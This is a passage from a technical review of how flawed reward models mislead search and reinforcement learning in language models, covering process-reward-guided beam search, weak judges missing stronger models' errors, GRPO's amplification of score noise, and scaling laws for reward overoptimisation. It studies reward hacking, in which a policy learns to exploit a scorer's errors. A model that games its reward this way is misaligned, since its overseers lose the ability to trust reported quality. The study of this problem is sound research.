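With the outcome scorer and 32 solutions, search trailed by 23.9 points on level 5, and by 32.8 when level 5 was new. This is the closest these experiments come to a direct test of the conjecture on unfamiliar questions, and the result is in the direction it predicts. But difficulty mattered more than novelty. The deficit with the outcome scorer grew by about 21 points from level 1 to level 5, and by only 9 more when level 5 was new. With the process scorer, leaving out a level added 1 or 2 points to a deficit that was already very large.

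The comparison doesn't isolate the scorer, either, because Yu and colleagues also left the level out of the language model's fine-tuning. Good partial solutions were probably rarer as a result, which makes the choice harder for any scorer. A harder problem from the same competition-style benchmark is also only mildly unfamiliar.

To find out why searches failed, the researchers took partial solutions from searches with the outcome scorer and had the language model finish each one several times (4 times on GSM8K, 16 on MATH). They counted a partial solution as viable if any attempt reached the right answer. They then attributed each failed search either to the language model producing no viable candidate at some step or to the scorer discarding all the viable ones. The scorer discarded all the viable candidates in 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and the problems. This share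 was no higher than usual on the levels left out of training (84% and 81%), which again suggests that scorers struggle with selection even on familiar problems.

Increasing the number of candidate first steps to 256 produced viable ones on more problems, but the scorers' success at keeping a viable one improved only slightly, levelled off or fell.

Making the choice partly random did help. The researchers replaced the strict ranking with a lottery that gave higher-scoring candidates better odds. On level 5 problems left out of training, the best of the three lotteries they tried was the one closest to a uniform draw. It kept at least one viable candidate 11 percentage points more often than the strict ranking did. This doesn't show that the scores were worthless there. Only one of the candidates kept has to be viable, so the lottery may have done better because it spreads its picks, while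 the eight top-scoring candidates may be near-copies of one another.

Lack of variety probably explains some of search's deficit too. Solutions that survive a beam search often share their early steps, so 32 of them are less varied than 32 independent attempts. Pass@k also assumes there is a way to identify the right answer among the samples. A proof checker can do this, but without one a reward model would have to choose, and the best-of-n trap would return. The study used only 7B models and didn't test whether larger scorers or more training data would reduce the problem.

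### Errors that compound, and a search that fails without any

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses mathematically why step-by-step selection is fragile. It models each score as the true value of a partial solution plus a limited bias and random noise. Keeping the highest score therefore favours candidates with large positive errors. On a hard problem, hopeless candidates usually outnumber viable ones, so they have more chances to score highly by luck. Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but it also adds hopeless ones that might outscore it.

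The risk compounds with each step. If a search that keeps one candidate has a 5% chance of losing the last viable path at each step, it still has a viable path after 10 steps 60% of the time, and after 30 steps only 21% of the time. Keeping w candidates reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the search still fails if at least w candidates that can't lead to a solution outscore every viable one. Long solutions, for which search seems most useful, are therefore the most exposed to scoring errors. The Game of 24, on which *Tree of Thoughts* did so well, takes only three steps.

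Joo and Klabjan cite Cinquin and colleagues (2025), who found that tree search guided by a process reward model did worse than plain best-of-n, especially in deeper searches and on unfamiliar problems. Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep high-scoring partial solutions that differ from one another, so that solutions sharing the same error can't fill the whole beam. This improved guided search by 17 to 35% on average without retraining the reward model, so at least part of the failure comes from how the search uses the scores.

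A theoretical result separates the two causes completely. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, construct a problem in which beam search fails even though its guide contains no errors. An answer is a string of H zeros and ones, and the language model picks each digit at random. Take H = 20:

- If the first digit is 1, the reward is always 1/512.
- If the first digit is 0 and the last ten digits are all 0, the reward is 1.
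- Any other string earns nothing.

The guide gives each partial string its exact average reward when the language model completes it at random. For the first ten digits, a string that starts with 1 has a value of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, since the chance of ten zeros in a row is 1/1,024. Every string starting with 1 outranks every string starting with 0. By the tenth digit there are 512 strings starting with 1, so a beam search that keeps 512 or fewer drops every string starting with 0. It finishes with a reward of 1/512, although a reward of 1 was available. The beam width needed to avoid this doubles with every two digits added to the string. A method that samples answers in proportion to their reward would average at least 1/3 here.

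The guide accurately scores the average result of continuing from a point, but a search for the best answer needs the best result reachable from there. If the guide scored that instead, beam search would find the top answer even if it kept only one string. Researchers usually train guides to predict the average because they can estimate it by letting the language model finish the answer many times. The example is contrived, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search does better than sampling on some other problems. But the example shows that search can fail even with a reward model that generalises perfectly, a possibility the DeepSeekMath conjecture leaves out.

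The same paper shows how small errors build up when a method samples each step according to the guide. In one example, the guide overrates partial answers that end in a particular letter by a small fraction ε. The gap between the resulting distribution over complete answers and the intended one grows with answer length H, roughly as ε√H, until the two have little in common. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method that sometimes deletes its latest steps and tries again, and they prove that for a broad class of errors its accuracy doesn't fall as answers get longer.

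### When the answers come from a stronger model

Reward models transfer fairly well to attempts by an unfamiliar model, as *Divergent Paths* found for AI agents. They do worse when the unfamiliar model is stronger than the one they learned from. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy that improves becomes stronger than the model that supplied the reward model's training data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, trained several process reward models on solutions by DeepSeekMath's 7B instruction-tuned model. They then used these reward models to choose among solutions by OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which is much better at math and solved 66.2% of a set of MATH problems in one attempt. Choosing the best of 4 solutions raised accuracy to between 67.5% and 69.2%, depending on which of three kinds of label the reward model used. Choosing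 from 64 solutions added little. Accuracy was between 68.3% and 70.4%, and for two of the three kinds of label it was about 1 point lower than when choosing from 16.

They saw a similar slowdown when reward models trained on data from a weaker Mistral model scored answers from DeepSeekMath-RL, the model produced by the reinforcement learning run behind the conjecture. They attribute this to the step labels, which came from the weaker model's continuations. A sound step gets a low label if the weaker model could never finish the solution from it, so the reward model learns to penalise approaches that a stronger model could complete.

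The mismatch is unlikely to be the full explanation. Zhang and colleagues also saw signs of reward hacking at large n when the solutions came from the same DeepSeekMath model that had supplied the training data. The size of the reward model also mattered. On the Mistral model's solutions to MATH problems, results stopped improving after 16 samples with a one-billion-parameter reward model, but were still improving at 64 with a three-billion-parameter one (from 38.9% to 41.9%).

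A larger study, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), directly measured how well language models detect a stronger model's errors. In it, 15 language models solved problems and judged one another's solutions. The judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict and had no answer key. The study recorded how often a judge accepted correct solutions (the true positive rate) and how often it rejected wrong ones (the true negative rate).

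Judges recognised correct solutions by strong models slightly more often than those by weak ones, but they were much worse at catching strong models' errors. As a judge, the large open model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly all the judges, and in general knowledge and verbal reasoning as well as mathematics.

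Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer, leaving no visible sign of the mistake. Zhou and colleagues used a separate language model to check solutions for surface errors and found fewer in those from more capable models.

Verification helped middling models more than strong ones. On fairly easy problems, keeping only the solutions that GPT-4o accepted cut the gap between two Google models, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. When strong models wrote the solutions, GPT-4o helped little more than a 7B verifier did, because neither could detect many of the mistakes.

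These judges were general-purpose language models that hadn't been trained on any particular author's solutions, so their trouble with Qwen3-32B probably comes more from the subtlety of the errors than from unfamiliar inputs. If so, retraining a reward model on the policy's latest answers would help only if the reward model learned to follow the reasoning more closely.

### From search to training

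These results support the first half of the DeepSeekMath conjecture. Reward models do misjudge answers found by search, and they probably do so more often on harder or less familiar questions. The search experiments don't test the second half, that reinforcement learning against such a reward model would only stabilise the policy's distribution, because the language model's weights stayed fixed and its ability couldn't change.

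In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite the fall from 68% to 17% as a sign that a fixed test may understate how often a policy under training finds exploitable errors. They add that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning, but they mention a related result from training, in which a fixed process reward model became less accurate as the policy changed.

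There are reasons to expect a similar effect in training, though its size may differ. Best-of-n returns only the top answer, so one overrated candidate decides the outcome, whereas GRPO learns from the whole group. If one answer in a thousand is overrated, only about 6% of groups of 64 would include one, usually alongside a dozen or so correct answers that training also reinforces. But small effects accumulate over training. One pass through DeepSeekMath's 144,000 questions, with 64 answers each, produces about 9 million answers, of which around 9,000 would be overrated at that rate. These would do the most damage if they shared a feature that the policy could learn to produce.

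The link is more direct when developers use search to choose the training data. A common method samples many solutions to a problem and trains the model to prefer one that passes a check to one that fails. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) works out how often the passing solution is actually wrong:

share of passing solutions that are wrong = (1 − α)ε / ρ

Here α is the chance that the model solves the problem, ε is the share of wrong solutions that pass the check, and ρ is the share of all solutions that pass. Suppose the check accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of passing solutions are then wrong if the model solves the problem half the time, but about half are wrong if it solves the problem 1% of the time. In the paper's measurements, false positives were also more common among solutions that passed only after many attempts. The hardest problems, from which a model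 has the most to learn, therefore contribute the least reliable examples.

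## What does reinforcement learning teach when the reward model cannot tell right from wrong?

A reward model that cannot recognise correct answers still produces scores, and what the policy learns depends on the pattern in those scores. If every answer gets the same score, training teaches nothing. If scores rise with how typical an answer looks, training concentrates the policy on the answers it already gave most often. If a wrong answer scores well above the others, training teaches the policy to give that answer. A short formula for the policy that training would eventually reach describes these outcomes exactly.

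### The ideal result of training

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sums run over all possible answers y. Without the second term, the best policy would give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

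With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives in a few lines, starts by rearranging this definition into r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting that for r(y) in the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

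Korbak and colleagues read this result as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. For any two answers a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

Training multiplies the old odds by a factor that depends only on the gap between the scores. On this reading, a flawed reward model supplies false evidence, and β sets how much weight training gives it.

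When β is small, training greatly amplifies differences in reward. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two answers, one of which 80% of raters prefer. If a reward model learns this preference exactly, its scores for the two answers differ by log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favor of the preferred answer by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the two answers started out equally likely, the policy would end up giving the preferred one 99.9999% of the time. If the reward model mildly favors the wrong answer, the same arithmetic makes the policy give that answer almost every time.

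Real training usually stops well before this point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian reading holds as training converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain some patterns in real runs, such as reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula predicts the direction in which a reward pushes the policy better than it predicts where the policy will be when training stops.

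### One question, four rewards

Suppose a question has three possible answers. The reference model gives A, which is correct, with probability 0.3, and the wrong answers B and C with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. The formula gives these results for four different rewards:

| Reward | β | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The same for every answer | any | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
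| 1 for A, 0 for the others | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Log of the reference probability | 1 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| 1 for C, 0 for the others | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

The constant reward cancels out when Z rescales the probabilities. The correct reward multiplies A's odds against each wrong answer by e², about 7.4, and the mistaken reward does the same for C. With the log-probability reward, exp(r/β) equals π₀(y), so the formula squares each probability before rescaling. That reward contains no information about which answer is right, but it still changes the policy, and accuracy falls from 30% to 24%.

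The probability of A never drops below 0.13, so pass@64 stays close to 100% whether the reward is right, wrong or empty. A flat pass@k curve, such as the one in the DeepSeekMath experiment, therefore does not by itself show that the reward model is weak. Majority voting over many samples does distinguish the correct reward, because it returns A only after training with that reward.

### Scorers that favour familiar answers

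The log-probability reward is an extreme case of a scorer that prefers answers the reference model would typically write. A more realistic scorer might combine this preference with some real information about quality:

r(y) = q(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here q is the true quality and α is the strength of the preference for typical answers. Putting this into the formula gives a policy proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( q(y)/β )

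If the reward model cannot judge correctness on some question, its version of q is the same for every answer, so the trained distribution depends only on the power of π₀. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely, much as lowering the sampling temperature does. This is pure sharpening, and here the DeepSeekMath conjecture that training only stabilises the distribution would be literally true.

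Whether sharpening helps depends on how often the policy's most likely answer is right. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the policy gives the right answer with probability 0.6 on 70 of them and 0.4 on the other 30. Its accuracy is 54%. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities raises this to 58%, and sharpening until the policy always gives its most likely answer raises it to 70%. If the split is 30 and 70 instead, accuracy starts at 46%, drops to 42% after squaring, and ends at 30%. A scorer that sharpens the policy can therefore raise accuracy on familiar questions and lower it on unfamiliar ones, where the most likely answer is more often wrong.

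Majority voting over many samples would also achieve the 70% before any training. Pure sharpening lets the policy reach roughly that accuracy in one attempt, so it should do little to raise maj@k. The two accuracies match only approximately because training acts on whole solutions, and many solutions can share a final answer. DeepSeekMath's maj@k did rise, which suggests that its reward model carried information about correctness on those familiar questions.

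An accurate reward can widen the spread of answers, which a reward based only on familiarity would never do. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that produces a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. A correct reward that multiplies the odds of the right answer by nine leaves each answer at 50%, so the policy becomes less certain as it becomes more accurate.

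In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report evidence that human preferences contain such a bias. They used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more probable text more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 when one large base model supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when another did. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that this preference acts as a tiebreaker, so when many answers are equally good, as with jokes about coffee, training concentrates on the most typical one.

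These values of α should not be used directly in the exponent, though, because the researchers measured log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Some of the preference may also be reasonable, since predictable text is often clearer. DeepSeekMath's labels came from an answer key, not from human raters. A reward model trained on such labels could still learn a similar preference, because solutions that look typical of a competent model are usually right. On questions where the typical solution is wrong, the reward model would then tend to favor the wrong answer.

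He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a theorem about the limit of repeated sharpening. The reward goes to whichever answer is most common among the policy's own samples. If that answer stays the most common and each update makes it more likely, the policy converges to giving it every time. In the three-answer example, the policy would end up always giving B.

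They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for its own confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's original preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, training changed two answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Why GRPO amplifies small differences

A reward model that cannot judge a question is harmless if it gives every answer exactly the same score, because every GRPO advantage is then zero. But a neural network is unlikely to do that. Its scores will differ slightly for irrelevant reasons, such as wording, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which gives small differences as much weight as large ones.

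*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) states that unless all the scores are equal, the squared advantages in a group of G answers add up to G − 1, whatever the scale of the rewards. If one answer in a group of eight scores slightly above seven tied ones, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35. The advantages would be the same if one answer were correct and the other seven were wrong.

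*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) applies this to noisy reward models. If a score is true quality plus independent noise with variance τ², the variance of the scores in a group is about Var(quality) + τ². Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. On a familiar question, differences in quality might spread the scores by 0.30, so quality would account for 97% of the variance. On an unfamiliar question, they might spread the scores by only 0.02, so quality would account for 14%, yet GRPO would make equally large updates on both questions.

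Dividing the reward by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, also weakens the KL penalty where the reward model is least informative. GRPO doesn't divide the penalty, so the effect on their balance is the same as multiplying the penalty's coefficient, β, by σ. DeepSeekMath uses a β of 0.04, so if σ were only 0.05, the penalty would restrain the policy as weakly as a β of 0.002 would without the division.

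The same paper tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, with and without the division. The reward came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, and GPT-4o judged the results. Removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general chat prompts, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and on creative writing prompts from another benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. Variety still fell, though slightly less. A count of distinct answers to open-ended prompts dropped from 5.28 before training to 2.08 with standard GRPO, and to 2.28 without the division. Most of the loss of variety must therefore have had another cause.

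In mathematics, with exact rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation made little difference, because such rewards leave no tiny differences to magnify. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that when a group of eight answers includes both right and wrong ones, the standard deviation always lies between 0.354 and 0.535. Answer keys therefore have a practical advantage over learned scorers, separate from their accuracy. If all eight answers are wrong, an answer key produces no update, whereas a learned scorer might rank them, and the policy would then be trained on that ranking.

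Adding a small extra reward to an exact one can bring the problem back. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied AI agents that rarely succeeded at long tasks. When every attempt in a group failed, the tiny extra reward was the only source of variation between attempts, and GRPO magnified that variation to full size. Whether the algorithm divided by the standard deviation was enough to separate catastrophic runs from benign ones.

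Purely random errors would largely cancel over many groups. But a trained reward model gives the same answer the same score each time and tends to give similar answers similar scores, so its errors repeat, and reinforcement learning can exploit many of them.

A policy with little to learn from its rewards can also drift towards generic reasoning. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language model agents and sorted the prompts into six groups by reward variance. In the group with the lowest variance, the gradient from the rewards was smallest but still substantial, and it contained almost no useful information. The KL penalty and a bonus for varied output do not depend on what the prompt asks, and the gradient from them was about the same size in all six groups.

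Under those conditions, the agents came to produce reasoning that varied from one attempt to the next but would have suited almost any prompt. The researchers call this template collapse. A measure of how closely the reasoning depended on the prompt correlated with final performance at 0.39, while measures of variety correlated slightly negatively with it. Training only on the prompts with the most reward variance improved performance.

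### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Without GRPO's division, nearly equal scores slow learning down instead of magnifying noise. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning can be slow even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. The speed depends on the reward variance under the policy, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from it. Unlike ranking accuracy, this variance depends on how far apart the scores are, and only for answers that the policy is likely to give.

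In the three-answer example, suppose that B, though wrong, is better than C. One reward model gives A, B and C scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which ranks them correctly. Another gives them 1, 0 and 0.5, which misranks B and C. Plain policy gradient training pushes an answer up in proportion to its score minus the policy's average score. For A, that difference is 0.009 with the first reward model and 0.6 with the second, so the less accurate model initially pushes the correct answer up about 67 times as hard.

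Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. The proof relies on language models using a softmax function to turn internal scores into probabilities. With softmax, the gradient shrinks when all the likely answers receive rewards close to the average. The higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot quickly grow again during training.

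A second theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. It shows that training this policy against a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality arbitrarily slowly. Training against a reward model that misranks almost every pair of answers can still be fast if that model gives a very high score to one good answer that the policy already produces with reasonable probability.

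To test this, the researchers used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five weaker reward models on its judgments. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback. The answers to some prompts came from the policy itself and the rest from UltraFeedback, in a proportion that varied across the five models. A sixth reward model ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but gave them scores that were closer together. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against each of the six reward models, and also against ArmoRM directly.

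| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Exact ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

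Training on the perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range improved true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the weaker reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

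The negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general. It comes from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, and they report that the relationship can change with the choice of reward models. The weaker models' advantage was also temporary, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner with them and could decline.

High variance in a reward model's scores does not help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise to match. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, because a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's.

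These results help explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n better than it predicts reinforcement learning. Best-of-n needs only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. GRPO falls between the two, since dividing by the standard deviation should largely undo a uniform shrinking of the scores. GRPO is therefore a good choice when small score differences are accurate, but a poor one when they are noise.

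### Can reweighting create an answer that was not there?

The formula for the ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that reinforcement learning from human feedback can only amplify capacities the base model already has. The paper defines a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero.

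The argument is valid for the ideal policy, whether the reward model is perfect or bad. If it also held for real training, even a reward model that handled unfamiliar inputs well could not make the language model more capable, and the hopeful half of the DeepSeekMath conjecture would be false.

However, the condition it depends on almost never holds. Wu and colleagues note that softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every answer within the length limit has a positive probability too. By Lv and colleagues' definition, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, already has the capacity to solve olympiad problems. Every model has every ability under this definition, so it cannot be used to show that training adds no new ones.

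The formula greatly overestimates how often the policy will give answers that are rare but possible under the reference model. With β = 0.04, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e²⁵, about 72 billion. The policy would then give an answer more than 99.99% of the time even if the reference model gives it only once in a million attempts.

Finite sampling prevents this in practice. GRPO can reward only the answers it samples, and a group of 64 samples would include a one-in-a-million answer about once in every 16,000 groups. Until that answer is sampled, nothing directly raises its probability, which may fall as training makes other answers more likely. Nucleus sampling can even make some answers impossible to draw. Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal reweighting with a correct reward never lowers pass@k. Real training evidently departs from that ideal, since in the trained models they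 tested, more questions went from solved to unsolved than the reverse.

A model may still be able to produce an answer that training has made rare. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examined arithmetic problems with several valid routes to a solution. Reinforcement learning made some routes so unlikely that the policy completed them in only 1.8% of unaided attempts. When given only the opening of such a route, the policy completed it 21.2% of the time. The largest drop in probability was at the first number, which determined the route. Training had mostly made the policy less likely to start the route, and had reduced its ability to finish much less.

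The formula also treats the policy as though it stored a separate list of probabilities for each question. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so training on one changes its answers to others. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the answers that earned the highest reward were mostly wrong. The model went from wrong answers to right ones on two problems it had not trained on. Reweighting the answers to the training problems cannot by itself explain this. DeepSeekMath showed similar transfer, improving on Chinese questions after training on English ones.

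Shared weights matter more when training consists of many successive updates. Suppose a hard problem requires ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. A full solution has a one in ten billion chance, so no practical amount of sampling would find it. If training on easier problems raises each step's probability to 0.5, the full solution appears about once in 1,000 attempts, often enough for reinforcement learning to find it and reward it directly. Some developers also replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time, as in the ProRL training runs that Wu and colleagues studied, so that the KL penalty no longer pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

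This route to new solutions depends on the reward model at every stage. The model must score correct steps above wrong ones on the easier problems, and then do the same for the first correct solutions to harder problems, which the policy will produce rarely and among many wrong attempts. If it scores a familiar-looking mistake above the correct solution, the same successive updates will make the mistake more common and the correct solution harder to find.

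## What happens to true quality as optimisation against a flawed reward model increases?

A flawed reward model can still improve a policy until over-optimisation sets in and the true reward starts to fall. Finding that turning point requires measuring true quality many times in each run, which would take a huge number of human comparisons. To avoid this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with another reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

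### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers written by the policy, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

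The labels in this experiment match the true reward by construction and contain no human disagreement. If the gold score falls, it must be because the proxy did not learn the gold model's preferences well enough.

The researchers used d, the square root of a policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, to measure how far the policy had moved. For best-of-n sampling, they could calculate d from n alone, since KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, or d = 2.4.

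The square root of KL is a natural scale for plotting reward gains. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that if the reference model's rewards have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the average reward can rise at most in proportion to √KL. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best possible policy gains exactly σ√(2 KL), which is a straight line when plotted against d.

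### The two laws

The measured gold scores bent away from a straight line and eventually turned down. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted them well, where R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. A larger α makes true quality rise faster with optimisation, and a larger β makes it peak earlier and lower.

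The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its gain over the starting value is βd. It returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), about 2.72 times as far out as the peak.

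With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula for reinforcement learning gives:

| d | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations of the gold score. At 54.6 nats the policy is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse.

Both formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from theory. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold very close to that point. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

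Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and more KL to over-optimise. Some changes to a policy, such as switching between two equally good phrasings, add to the KL without affecting reward. A given number of nats therefore can't serve as a safe limit for every method. Plotting gold score against proxy score instead made the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

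### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks in true quality. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in β matter a great deal because the peak's position depends on it exponentially. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to 20, and its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

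With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons as training data, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, and optimising against them achieved little. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and after one pass through 2,000 comparisons the average loss on held-out pairs was 0.686. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the old ones. Four passes through the same 2,000 reduced the loss only to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly than increasing the proxy's size did.

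Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The more capable policy did not exploit the proxy sooner in this experiment, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of different sizes to write stories. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from votes on Reddit stories. Smaller judges, trained on the gold model's choices, compared pairs of each policy's stories, and the policy learned from these comparisons through an online form of DPO. With a four-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, the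 two smallest policies were still near their best gold ratings at the end of the 460 recorded steps. The four-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320. The largest policy, with eight billion parameters, reached the highest peak but began to decline first, after around step 130.

Raychev and colleagues also found that increasing the judge's size kept helping even after the judge was larger than the policy. The best results for a 4-billion-parameter policy came from a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its verdict without reasoning.

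### The KL penalty as early stopping

The KL penalty did little to prevent over-optimisation in the Gao experiments. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold score at the same KL. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, but stopping training earlier without a penalty would have given the same gold score. At a given KL, the penalised policy had a higher proxy score, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

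Lambert's textbook states that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues saw no such benefit, but they warned that their result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

Theory offers some support for the early-stopping account. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that penalising KL and capping it are equivalent for an ideal optimiser. Changing the penalty only moves the ideal policy along a single curve of reward against KL. Adjusting the penalty can therefore set a good stopping point, but it can't correct the reward model's errors.

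A penalty can also stop the policy too early. Raychev and colleagues varied the KL coefficient from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the smallest value produced the stories with the highest gold-model ratings. The logged KL reached only about 0.9 nats in that run and 0.06 in the most heavily penalised one. These policies had probably not diverged enough for over-optimisation to outweigh the gains.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

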